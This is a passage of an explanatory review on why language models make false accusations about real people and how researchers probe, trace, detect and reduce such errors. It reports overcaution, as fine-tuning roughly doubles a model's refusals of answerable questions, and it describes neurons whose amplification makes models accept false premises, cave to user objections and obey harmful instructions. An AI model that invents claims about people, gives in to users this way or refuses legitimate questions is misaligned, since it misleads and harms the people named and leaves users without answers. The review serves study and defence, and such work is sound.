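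The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open models whose full training text is searchable, so they could check how often a sample of the names appeared in it. Depending on the type of fact, a typical real name appeared about 100 to 2,000 times, while a typical invented name appeared at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, probes at the end of a name separated real from invented names with scores above 0.9. A second probe, placed just before the answer, could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a general answer.

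The models did not combine the two kinds of information. They overwhelmingly gave specific answers, even about invented people, for whom no specific answer could be right. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities the models assigned to specific false endings and general true ones. The larger models still assigned higher probability to the specific endings, and a longer description of the person widened the gap. Only the smallest models assigned higher probability to the general endings.

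Pythia models are older base models that were not trained to admit ignorance, so results from them are weak evidence about current chatbots. The comparison may also be partly unfair, because some of the general endings are phrases that few writers would use. For example, "was born in his hometown" is true of most people but rarely written, so a model that predicts text well should give it a low probability whether or not it has learned about the person.

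The idea is still relevant to accusations. If ChatGPT had written only that Hood was connected with the Securency affair, the statement would have been true, but readers might have assumed he took part in the bribery. A safe general answer about a person has to avoid suggesting something worse than the facts support.

### Are people with a modest public record most exposed?

The default-refusal mechanism suggests that people of middling fame may be at particular risk. A model may decline to discuss a stranger and answer correctly about a celebrity. In between are people whose names it recognises but about whom it has stored few facts. The risk of a false answer is the product of two probabilities:

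$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers})$$

The second probability normally falls as a person becomes better known, but the first may rise. The figures below are invented to show how the two can combine.

| Person | Chance that a cautious model answers | Chance that an answer is wrong | False answers, cautious model | False answers, model that never declines |
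|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 95% |
| Modest public record | 70% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Celebrity | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Who is most exposed to false claims depends on the model. With a cautious model it is people with a modest public record, and with a model that never declines to answer it is private people.

The follow-up study of Polish names supports the prediction for models that never decline to answer. Bielik-11B's accuracy rose steadily from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of real entities to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. PLLuM-12B reached only 43% for the most-viewed tenth, and Qwen3-14B only 16%. Even the least-viewed people have some public record, because everyone in the dataset has a Polish Wikipedia article.

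The closest evidence on a cautious model comes from Gemma-4-12B in Brzezinka's first study. Gemma consistently declined to answer for 7 of the 42 famous athletes and gave five correct answers for at most 7 others, so the judge rejected at least one answer for at least 28 of them. Among the obscure athletes, it consistently declined for 28, so at most 14 could have received a false answer. The famous athletes were well known in Poland, but Gemma evidently knew little about many of them, so they fit the case that the hypothesis describes. The comparison is rough because the strict judge could also reject a refusal or a cut-off answer, and the study was not designed to test this question.

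Karpathy's example shows that fame does not by itself prevent false claims about a person. In the NameRank study, 86% of the models recognised him, although the study did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model did recognise him, but it apparently could not recall the fact that the user asked for. A model could make the same kind of error about a celebrity if a user asked about a minor lawsuit or an early job.

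In one result, however, general fame did not usually lead the three models to claim knowledge they lacked. Li and Shi looked at pairs in which a model had failed to recognise one entity, even though more of the 36 models recognised that entity than the other. The three models claimed to know more about the better-known entity in at most 9% of these comparisons, and often answered that they recognised neither. But there were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, and choosing between two names is a different task from writing a biography.

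None of these studies measured false accusations. The wrong answers they recorded were about birthplaces, professions, papers and sporting titles, and a model may be more careful when the answer would name a crime. The studies also included few, if any, people with no public record. The known cases of false accusations are not a representative sample, so they can't make up for what the studies leave out.

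A model could have recognised the names of Hood, Turley and the court reporter Martin Bernklau without storing the right facts about them. As far as anyone knows, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's name was not one a model would have recognised. If ChatGPT had a default of declining to answer, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, his unfamiliar name should have left it on. Either that version of ChatGPT had no effective default, or something else suppressed it, such as a partial match with another Norwegian name or details from earlier in the conversation.

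## Can one particular false claim be explained?

Research on default refusals suggests more than one way ChatGPT could have come to answer Holmen's question, but it does not show which one happened. It offers a general account of why models make things up about people. To explain this particular claim, an investigator would have to show why a specific version of ChatGPT, given a specific text, said that Holmen had committed murder. Similarly, a doctor can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing what caused a particular patient's tumour. Researchers can study the general question on any model they can download, but to explain a single claim they need the model that produced it and a record of everything that went into the answer.

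### What an investigator needs

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input. An investigator who has both can recompute the activations years later, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The investigator can feed in the recorded text up to the word before the accusation and read off the probability of every possible next word, without repeating the random choices that produced the answer. But this requires the whole input, which, besides the user's question, can include earlier messages, saved memories of previous chats, hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, retrieved web pages and, in a reasoning model, the working that came before the answer.

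Sampling settings determine how the software turns probabilities into a choice. A common one is the temperature $T$, which divides each word's score $s_i$ before the softmax step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two words are possible, and "praised" scores 2 points higher than "convicted". The probability of "convicted" is 12% at a temperature of 1 and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. With the same prompt, the model would therefore make the accusation about six times as often at the higher temperature, which the company chose.

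| What the investigator needs | Who usually has it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer; the name shown to users often covers several versions | As long as the developer's records do |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open model | Until the last copy is gone; public access to a commercial model may end much sooner |
| Full prompt and conversation | The user and the company running the chatbot | Until the user deletes it and the company's own retention period ends |
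| Hidden instructions | The company running the chatbot | The company can change them at any time, so old wording survives only in its archives |
| Retrieved pages | The company, if it saved copies | The live pages can change or disappear the same day |
| Sampling settings | The company running the chatbot | As long as its logs or configuration records do |

How long these records are kept depends on the company, the product and the customer's contract. In US litigation, a company generally has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so an early, specific complaint can prevent the routine deletion of evidence.

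Outsiders have had little of this material in the known cases. For Holmen they have only a screenshot, and Robby Starbuck's complaint against Google does not include the prompts. Wolf River's complaint records the searches and the listed sources, but Google's system may also have retrieved other pages.

### The dispute over H-Neurons

Even a complete record is of limited use without a reliable way to find causes inside the model. If a few identifiable neurons produced hallucinations, an expert could examine the same neurons for any disputed answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported such neurons in six open models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

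They asked each model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to the output of its MLP:

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's output vector at one token and $h^{(j)}$ is the part that neuron $j$ adds. They averaged these values over the words that carried the answer, such as a name or date, and separately over the remaining words. Then they trained a probe to recognise the answer words of false answers, as opposed to those of true answers and to filler words in either. The probe gives every neuron a weight $\theta_j$, and training minimises

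$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The second term penalizes every non-zero weight, so the probe keeps only a few neurons. Gao and colleagues called the ones with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine out of 459,000.

On new TriviaQA questions, the H-Neuron probes distinguished true answers from false ones with 70% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Probes built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons scored 56% to 68%. The H-Neuron probes also did better than the random-neuron probes on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, five of the H-Neuron probes scored between 72% and 97%, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43%, worse than guessing.

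To test whether the neurons play a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, followed misleading text, dropped correct answers when the user objected, and obeyed harmful instructions. The increase was not always steady, and in the smallest Gemma model the rate of giving in to objections rose and then fell. The experiment suggests that these neurons promote going along with the user in general, which could matter when someone asks about a lawsuit that never happened. It did not involve accusations against real people.

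Gao and colleagues found evidence in base models that H-Neurons arise in pretraining. Probes trained on the chat models still separated true from false answers when applied to the corresponding base models. Post-training also changed H-Neurons less than most neurons. On a scale where the average neuron scores 0.5 and the least changed scores 1, H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in one Mistral model. For the Gemma and Llama models, the paper reports only that the averages exceeded 0.58, so the difference from the average neuron may be small.

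*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) later tested how specific the neurons are. Probes scored 0.78 on average within the subject area they were trained on and 0.56 in other areas; chance is 0.5. The areas included law, finance, moral judgement and faults in computer code. The tasks were very different, and misjudging the tone of a financial sentence counted as a hallucination, so the result is weak evidence about whether the neurons work across different kinds of factual question.

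*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) is a re-examination closer to the original. The researchers used two small Gemma models and three sets of factual questions. They confirmed that a handful of neurons can predict false answers, then tested whether other neurons could too. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B. The last column shows how much two selections of neurons overlap when they are made from resampled versions of the same data. It is the number of neurons the selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two sets of eight with five in common would score 5/11, or 0.45.

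| Question set | Neurons selected | Detection score | Closely matched by an unselected neuron | Agreement between repeated selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 10 | 0.82 | 7 of 10 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.97 | 8 of 8 | 0.69 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.63 | 4 of 4 | 0.45 |

The instability has a known statistical cause. If two neurons rise and fall together, they predict false answers about equally well. The penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different set of questions can reverse the choice. When Cavus and colleagues used a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons remained among the top-ranked. No neuron was selected for all three question sets. But a probe trained on one set predicted errors on the others, so the signal seems to be spread over many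 neurons, with each selection picking out a few.

Cavus and colleagues also uphold the claim that the neurons have a causal effect as a group, but the effect was small. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, and lowered the other model's accuracy on BioASQ from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops were statistically significant compared with the unmodified models. But switching off random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, to 48.2%, so part of the drop on that test may have nothing to do with H-Neurons.

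The direction of the change is also unexpected, because removing a cause of false answers should not make a model less accurate. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that were more active in correct answers. They also did not check whether the intervention damaged the models' other abilities.

An expert could use H-Neurons to argue that an answer resembles a model's other false answers. But this evidence would not show that those neurons caused the accusation, because a second expert using slightly different questions could find different neurons that predict errors just as well.

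### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph looks better suited to explaining a single claim, because it maps the model's computation on one prompt. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that their published examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample" because they chose cases in which they had found something interesting. Someone who wants to explain a particular defamatory answer has to study the prompt that produced it, even if the method gives little insight there.

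Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the computation. The method uses a substitute for the model's MLPs, and whatever the substitute misses appears in the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret or trace to a cause. Researchers also group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting diagrams as subjective simplifications, so two experts could draw different diagrams for the same answer.

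The original method also takes attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a graph can show that the earlier "Sally" led the model to repeat the name, but not why the attention heads attended to that word. This gap would matter in a case like Bernklau's, where the main question may be why the model connected a defendant's actions with the reporter's name.

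Researchers have since tried to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method for identifying the signals that make an attention head focus on a particular word. The method needs only one run of the model and doesn't use an approximate substitute for the model.

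A graph can also miss part of the cause because it normally shows only active features. Recognizing a name may suppress a model's "can't answer" features, as probably happened with Karpathy, and this may lead the model to accuse someone. To find a suppressed feature, an investigator has to suspect it in advance or compare the prompt with a similar one in which the feature is active.

For these reasons, finding nothing proves little. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain mechanism produced an answer, and that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time if it were there. If the search fails, the probability falls only to

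$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%$$

This assumes that the method never reports an absent mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety audits, saying that a failure to find problems would justify only a "very modest update". A company could not use a graph without a harmful mechanism to show that its model lacked one.

### Tracing a claim to its training data

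People who read a false accusation often ask where the model got it. Influence functions try to answer this by estimating how the output would change if a particular text had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every text would settle the matter, but it would cost far too much. The usual estimate is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $z$ is a training text, $z'$ is the output and $L$ measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how that measure responds to small changes in the weights. $H$ corrects for the fact that some changes matter more than others. A high score means that learning from the training text would also have made the output more likely.

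In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores find the right texts. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, then looked at facts that only the models trained on the full text had learned. A good method should rank the removed sentences near the top. But on average, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%.

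Many of the other sentences mentioned only half of the fact, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, to about 15–17%, so models can often pick the right answer without them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame". If an expert traced an accusation to a newspaper article that merely mentioned the claimant, the newspaper might be wrongly blamed.

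News stories pose a further problem because many sites repeat them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A method called TRAK found the source document about 90% of the time when only one document stated the fact, but it found fewer than 10% of the source documents when 50 did. Irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's success almost to zero. A simple search for shared words worked well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained unusual terms.

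Yu, Wang and colleagues traced much of the failure to averaging scores over every word in a document, which obscures the few words that carry the fact. The standard measure of error also gives little weight to words that the model predicts confidently. If the model gives the key word a probability of 99%, that word's gradient is only 1% as large as under the measure they propose. When they used their measure and counted only the highest-scoring words, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The tests used small sets of invented facts, which the model had learned in a final round of training and for which the right answer was known.

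Attribution methods sometimes outperform word searches. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers deliberately corrupted the training facts so that shared words no longer revealed the source, and the attribution methods then did better. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues adjust a model towards and away from a given output, then check which training texts it predicts differently. They still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

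Exact text matching avoids these calculations. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The tool keeps the longer and more unusual passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. It works for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. If a model's training data is secret, only its developer could run such a search.

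A match is also easy to misread. The phrase "was sentenced to 21 years in prison" could appear in many reports about other people. Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that users should not treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A match that included both the claimant's full name and the accusation would be much more informative, because it would show that the falsehood existed before the model repeated it, but it would not prove that the model learned the falsehood from that document.

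### Claims that have no source text

Sometimes the training data contains no source for a false claim. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorted false answers by what the training data contained. In some cases, the model gave a wrong answer even though the correct fact was in the data, as often happened with US senators' education. In others, the data contained the error itself or a fact that the model took out of context. For example, many of the non-existent software packages that models recommended were named in the training data. The remaining answers matched neither a correct nor an incorrect fact in the data, so the model had presumably extended a general pattern.

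The story about Holmen may belong in this last group. The model could have learned how reports of murders in Norway usually read from thousands of texts, none of which mentioned him. Removing one of those texts would change almost nothing, so a method that scores documents one at a time might find no important source, even though the texts mattered together.

A false claim can also come from text that the model generated during training. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards the whole output, including any false statements, if the final answer is correct. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, answer the original question correctly and still receive the reward.

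Atmakuru and Goyal collected false statements of this kind from six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After the training step that rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. Retracting a statement barely affected how well the model retained it.

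The effect is modest, and the model chose false statements from a list rather than volunteering them. The questions concerned trivia and set stories, not private people. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a falsehood that no person wrote. An investigator could search every web page and book in the training data without finding it, and would also need the text generated during reinforcement learning, if the developer had kept it.

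### What an expert witness could say

The material available limits what an expert can responsibly say about one output. From a screenshot alone, an expert could list mechanisms that might have produced the claim and say which fit it better. In the Bernklau case, for example, conflation fits better than random invention, but the expert should present this as an inference from the output.

If the company has kept the retrieved pages, an expert can make a much firmer statement without looking inside the model. The expert can check whether the pages contain the accusation, and if they do, the text usually makes clear whom it concerns. In a case like Wolf River's, comparing the pages with the summary could show that the summary mistakenly linked the claimant to another company's lawsuit.

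An expert with the model's weights and the full input could run experiments on the disputed answer. Suppose the model gives "convicted" a probability of 40% after a mayor's name, but an average of 3% when the expert substitutes the names of 200 other mayors. The accusation depends on something the model associates with that name. If the probability falls to 2% when the expert removes one retrieved page, the accusation also depends on that page. Patching or steering could then narrow down where the model combines the two. The expert should repeat each test with reworded prompts, compare the results with those of equally strong changes to random components, and disclose attempts that found nothing.

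Such results would support a statement like "removing this page made the accusation much less likely in this version of the model". They would not show that a particular neuron was the only cause, that the accusation came from a particular training document, or that no other mechanism contributed. If the company has deleted that version, testing its successor shows only how the successor behaves.

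## Can internal signals catch or prevent false claims?

Detecting a false accusation is easier than explaining why a model made it, because a detector needs only a signal that tends to accompany false claims. Researchers have looked for such signals in models' activations and in how much a model's answers to the same question vary. They have also used these signals to train models to make fewer false claims.

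### Training a truth probe

Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a probe could predict whether a statement was true. Cundy and Gleave (2025) report in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the probe was right more than 80% of the time. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that the activations of Llama models differed between genuine answers and made-up ones.

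Chatbots often write long answers that mix true and false details, so a useful detector has to show which words are wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained one for this purpose. They had open models write detailed answers about subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or unsupported. Finally, they trained a probe to predict these labels. At each token $i$, the probe computes

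$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of activations at a late layer, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Software can compute this score while the model is writing, at almost no extra cost, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, since the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong.

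The labels contain errors. A person who independently checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe can learn these mistakes, and testing it on the same kind of labels won't reveal them.

How well a probe detects errors also depends on which token's activations it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found the strongest signal in the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, a probe at those words in a Mistral model scored 0.85. As with earlier probe scores, 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe at the end of the answer scored 0.71, and the best detector that used only the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. A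 probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76, so a developer could flag some risky questions in advance.

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 answers the model had generated to the same question. On questions the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, the probe's choices were much more accurate than the model's usual answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The activations can therefore contain information that helps identify the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one.

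### Measuring disagreement between answers

Behavioural detectors don't need access to activations. One of the best known is semantic entropy, from work by Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). The software puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a user asks what part a mayor played in a bribery case, and the model gives these five answers:

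| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| He was the whistleblower | Whistleblower |
| He reported the bribes | Whistleblower |
| He alerted the authorities | Whistleblower |
| He was convicted of bribery | Offender |
| He was the judge | Judge |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and about 1.61 if they all meant different things. Grouping by meaning matters because a method that compared only the wording would count five different answers, even though the first three mean the same thing.

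Obeso and colleagues compared semantic entropy with two kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B. The simpler probe leaves the model unchanged. The other adds a small set of trainable weights, which improves detection but can also alter the model's answers, so training includes a penalty for such changes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
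| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy also takes more computation, because the model has to answer each question several times. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a single-layer probe added about a tenth of a second per prompt once the activations were available, whereas a method similar to semantic entropy needed ten more runs of the model. However, anyone who can use a chatbot can try repeated sampling, including a person who has found a false claim about themselves.

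Probes are not always more accurate than simpler measures. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a basic measure of uncertainty about the next token scored 0.94 and the simple probe 0.92. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that the probability a model gave its own answer was a better detector than a probe in all the larger models they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67. However, their probes used only the first few positions of each answer and may have missed the words that Orgad and colleagues found most informative.

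### Do probes work on new subjects?

The medical and mathematical results above are encouraging because Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes on either test. A probe trained on one model also worked on text from another, usually scoring only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that an "observer" model can read another model's text and supply the activations. An outsider could therefore use an open model to check answers from a chatbot whose weights are secret.

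Other tests found much weaker transfer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. The probes rarely did better than output probabilities alone, except between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

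Flawed tests have also made detectors look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put the text of the correct answer in the model's prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without using the model. On HaluBench, where models answered freely, two probes trained on labelled examples still did well, averaging about 0.88 across twelve models. Methods that needed no labels performed close to chance.

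The sixth dataset, RAGTruth, is the most relevant to AI Overviews because it contains answers that models wrote from supplied documents. All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. *Grounding Probes* reports a better result on RAGTruth, an F1 score of 0.76. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, and 1 is perfect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of the benchmark's answers, so too few training examples may explain part of the difference. Neither result shows that probes can tell which company a retrieved page is about, which seems to have been the problem in Wolf River's case.

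A probe may fail on a new dataset because it has learned a shortcut. For instance, if wrong answers in the training data tend to be longer, the probe can score well by measuring length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) removed such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was right. They balanced the examples so that an answer's length or style no longer helped the probe predict this.

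These probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other datasets, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval without its supporting passages, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about many little-known subjects. The new method beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons. But its lowest score on PopQA, 0.57, is barely better than guessing, and PopQA is the closest of these tests to a question about a private person.

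### Falsehoods that resemble knowledge

Most detectors respond to signs that a model is guessing. They have more trouble with a wrong answer that comes from a strong association in the model's weights. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but the training text often mentions him together with Chicago.

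To separate such errors from guesses, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the name. In a Llama model, detectors scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the others. The model produced associated errors through an internal process that closely resembled the recall of a true fact.

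Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, and other errors made up 34%. For the subjects with the fewest readers, the figures were 1% and 94%. A detector could therefore work well on invented facts about little-known people but miss a larger share of the errors about public figures.

Brian Hood's case looks like an associated error, since his name appeared in the training text alongside a real bribery scandal. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find false names, dates and citations, but they note that the probes can miss the many false claims in which every person and event is real and only the relationship between them is wrong. The probes should therefore be better suited to catching the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT invented about Jonathan Turley than the false claim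 that Hood, a whistleblower, was a defendant.

Repeated sampling also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If all five answers in the example above had been "He was convicted of bribery", the semantic entropy would have been zero. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe scored 0.84 to 0.90 at recognising questions to which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising those to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. A model can even be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly when the question is worded differently. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found such errors at rates of 9% to 43% across its tests.

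Training can turn a guess into one of these confident errors. Atmakuru and Goyal showed that models memorise false statements from their own reasoning. They also found that the models' probability of abstaining on those points then fell by about 7% on average. A detector that relies on uncertainty may therefore work less well on falsehoods that training has reinforced.

If a model retrieves a news page that wrongly reports a conviction and copies the claim accurately, its repeated answers will probably agree, and a detector for unfaithful summaries will probably not flag them. Catching the error requires evidence from outside the page, such as a court record.

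### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises many false alarms if most claims are true. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims about people, of which 1 in 100 is false. A detector catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 false claims, but also 990 of the 9,900 true ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{1080} \approx 8\%$$

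The same detector looks much better on a test in which half the claims are false.

| Share of claims that are false | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The best probe in Obeso and colleagues' study caught about 70% of false details in long answers while flagging 10% of true ones. If 1 detail in 100 were false, only about 7% of the details it flagged would actually be false. *Grounding Probes* shows a similar effect in real data, where the F1 score fell from 0.76 overall to about 0.40 on text from two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers.

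A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more false claims through. Whether an alarm rate is acceptable also depends on what the chatbot does after an alarm. If every alarm blocked a claim, the chatbot in the example would suppress 11 true claims for each false one. If an alarm started a web search instead, the company would check only 1,080 of the 10,000 claims and still examine 90% of the false ones. It could reduce the work further by checking only statements that accuse someone of wrongdoing, though it is unknown how many of those are false.

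### Teaching a model to decline

A detector can also be used to make a chatbot abstain. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the detector's score for a token passed a threshold and replacing the answer with a statement that the model didn't know. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers considered this impractical for ordinary use.

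Developers can instead train the model to decline. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly and to keep answering those they had got right. Like detection, this training worked less well for errors that involved a strong association. The Llama model learned to refuse 82% of such questions when trained on errors without a strong association, but only 33% when trained on associated errors.

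Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. Developers train it to imitate good answers, but some of those answers contain facts it never learned in pretraining, so it may learn to state such details whether or not it has any basis for them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites experiments by Shi and colleagues in which fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to express ignorance, although probes could still separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

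Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning tries to avoid this by removing unfamiliar facts from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions and found that Recall Rewrite was the most effective. In this method, a separate model splits each training answer into individual claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if answers to at least two questions support it and answers to no more than two contradict it. A rewriting model then deletes the unknown claims, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, about 79% of the factual claims remained.

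The table compares Recall Rewrite with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 3,468 prompts. One test asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and the other asked about 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Test and training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
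|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, ordinary | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Biographies, Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |
| Mixed subjects, ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | about 2,500 |
| Mixed subjects, Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | about 1,200 |

In the biographies, unsupported claims fell by about 78% and supported ones by 49%. Much of the gain came from the model refusing to write, mostly about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated. The biographies it did write also improved. The share of their claims that were supported rose from 36% to 56%, though more than two in five were still unsupported.

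Becker and colleagues also varied only the proportion of factual claims in the training answers that were known to the model. When all were known, 52% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with about 40% when half were known and 39% when none were. Partly cleaning the training answers therefore made almost no difference on this test. The researchers say their current method is too expensive for large training sets.

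The model also refused more unanswerable questions. In one test that replaced real concepts with invented ones, it refused 79% of them, up from 51%. However, the paper's figures imply that its refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24% to 47%, and roughly doubled in two similar tests. The share of all questions it handled correctly rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in two of the three tests and fell by about 2 in the other. The model's average score on coding, mathematics and other general tests fell by less than a point.

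### Steering away from errors

If a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true answers from false ones, pushing the activations along that direction might correct the false ones. Roy and colleagues tried this at six strengths on seven models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and it corrected none of the wrong answers. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might do better, but the result shows that a signal can be useful for detecting an error even if changing it doesn't correct the error.

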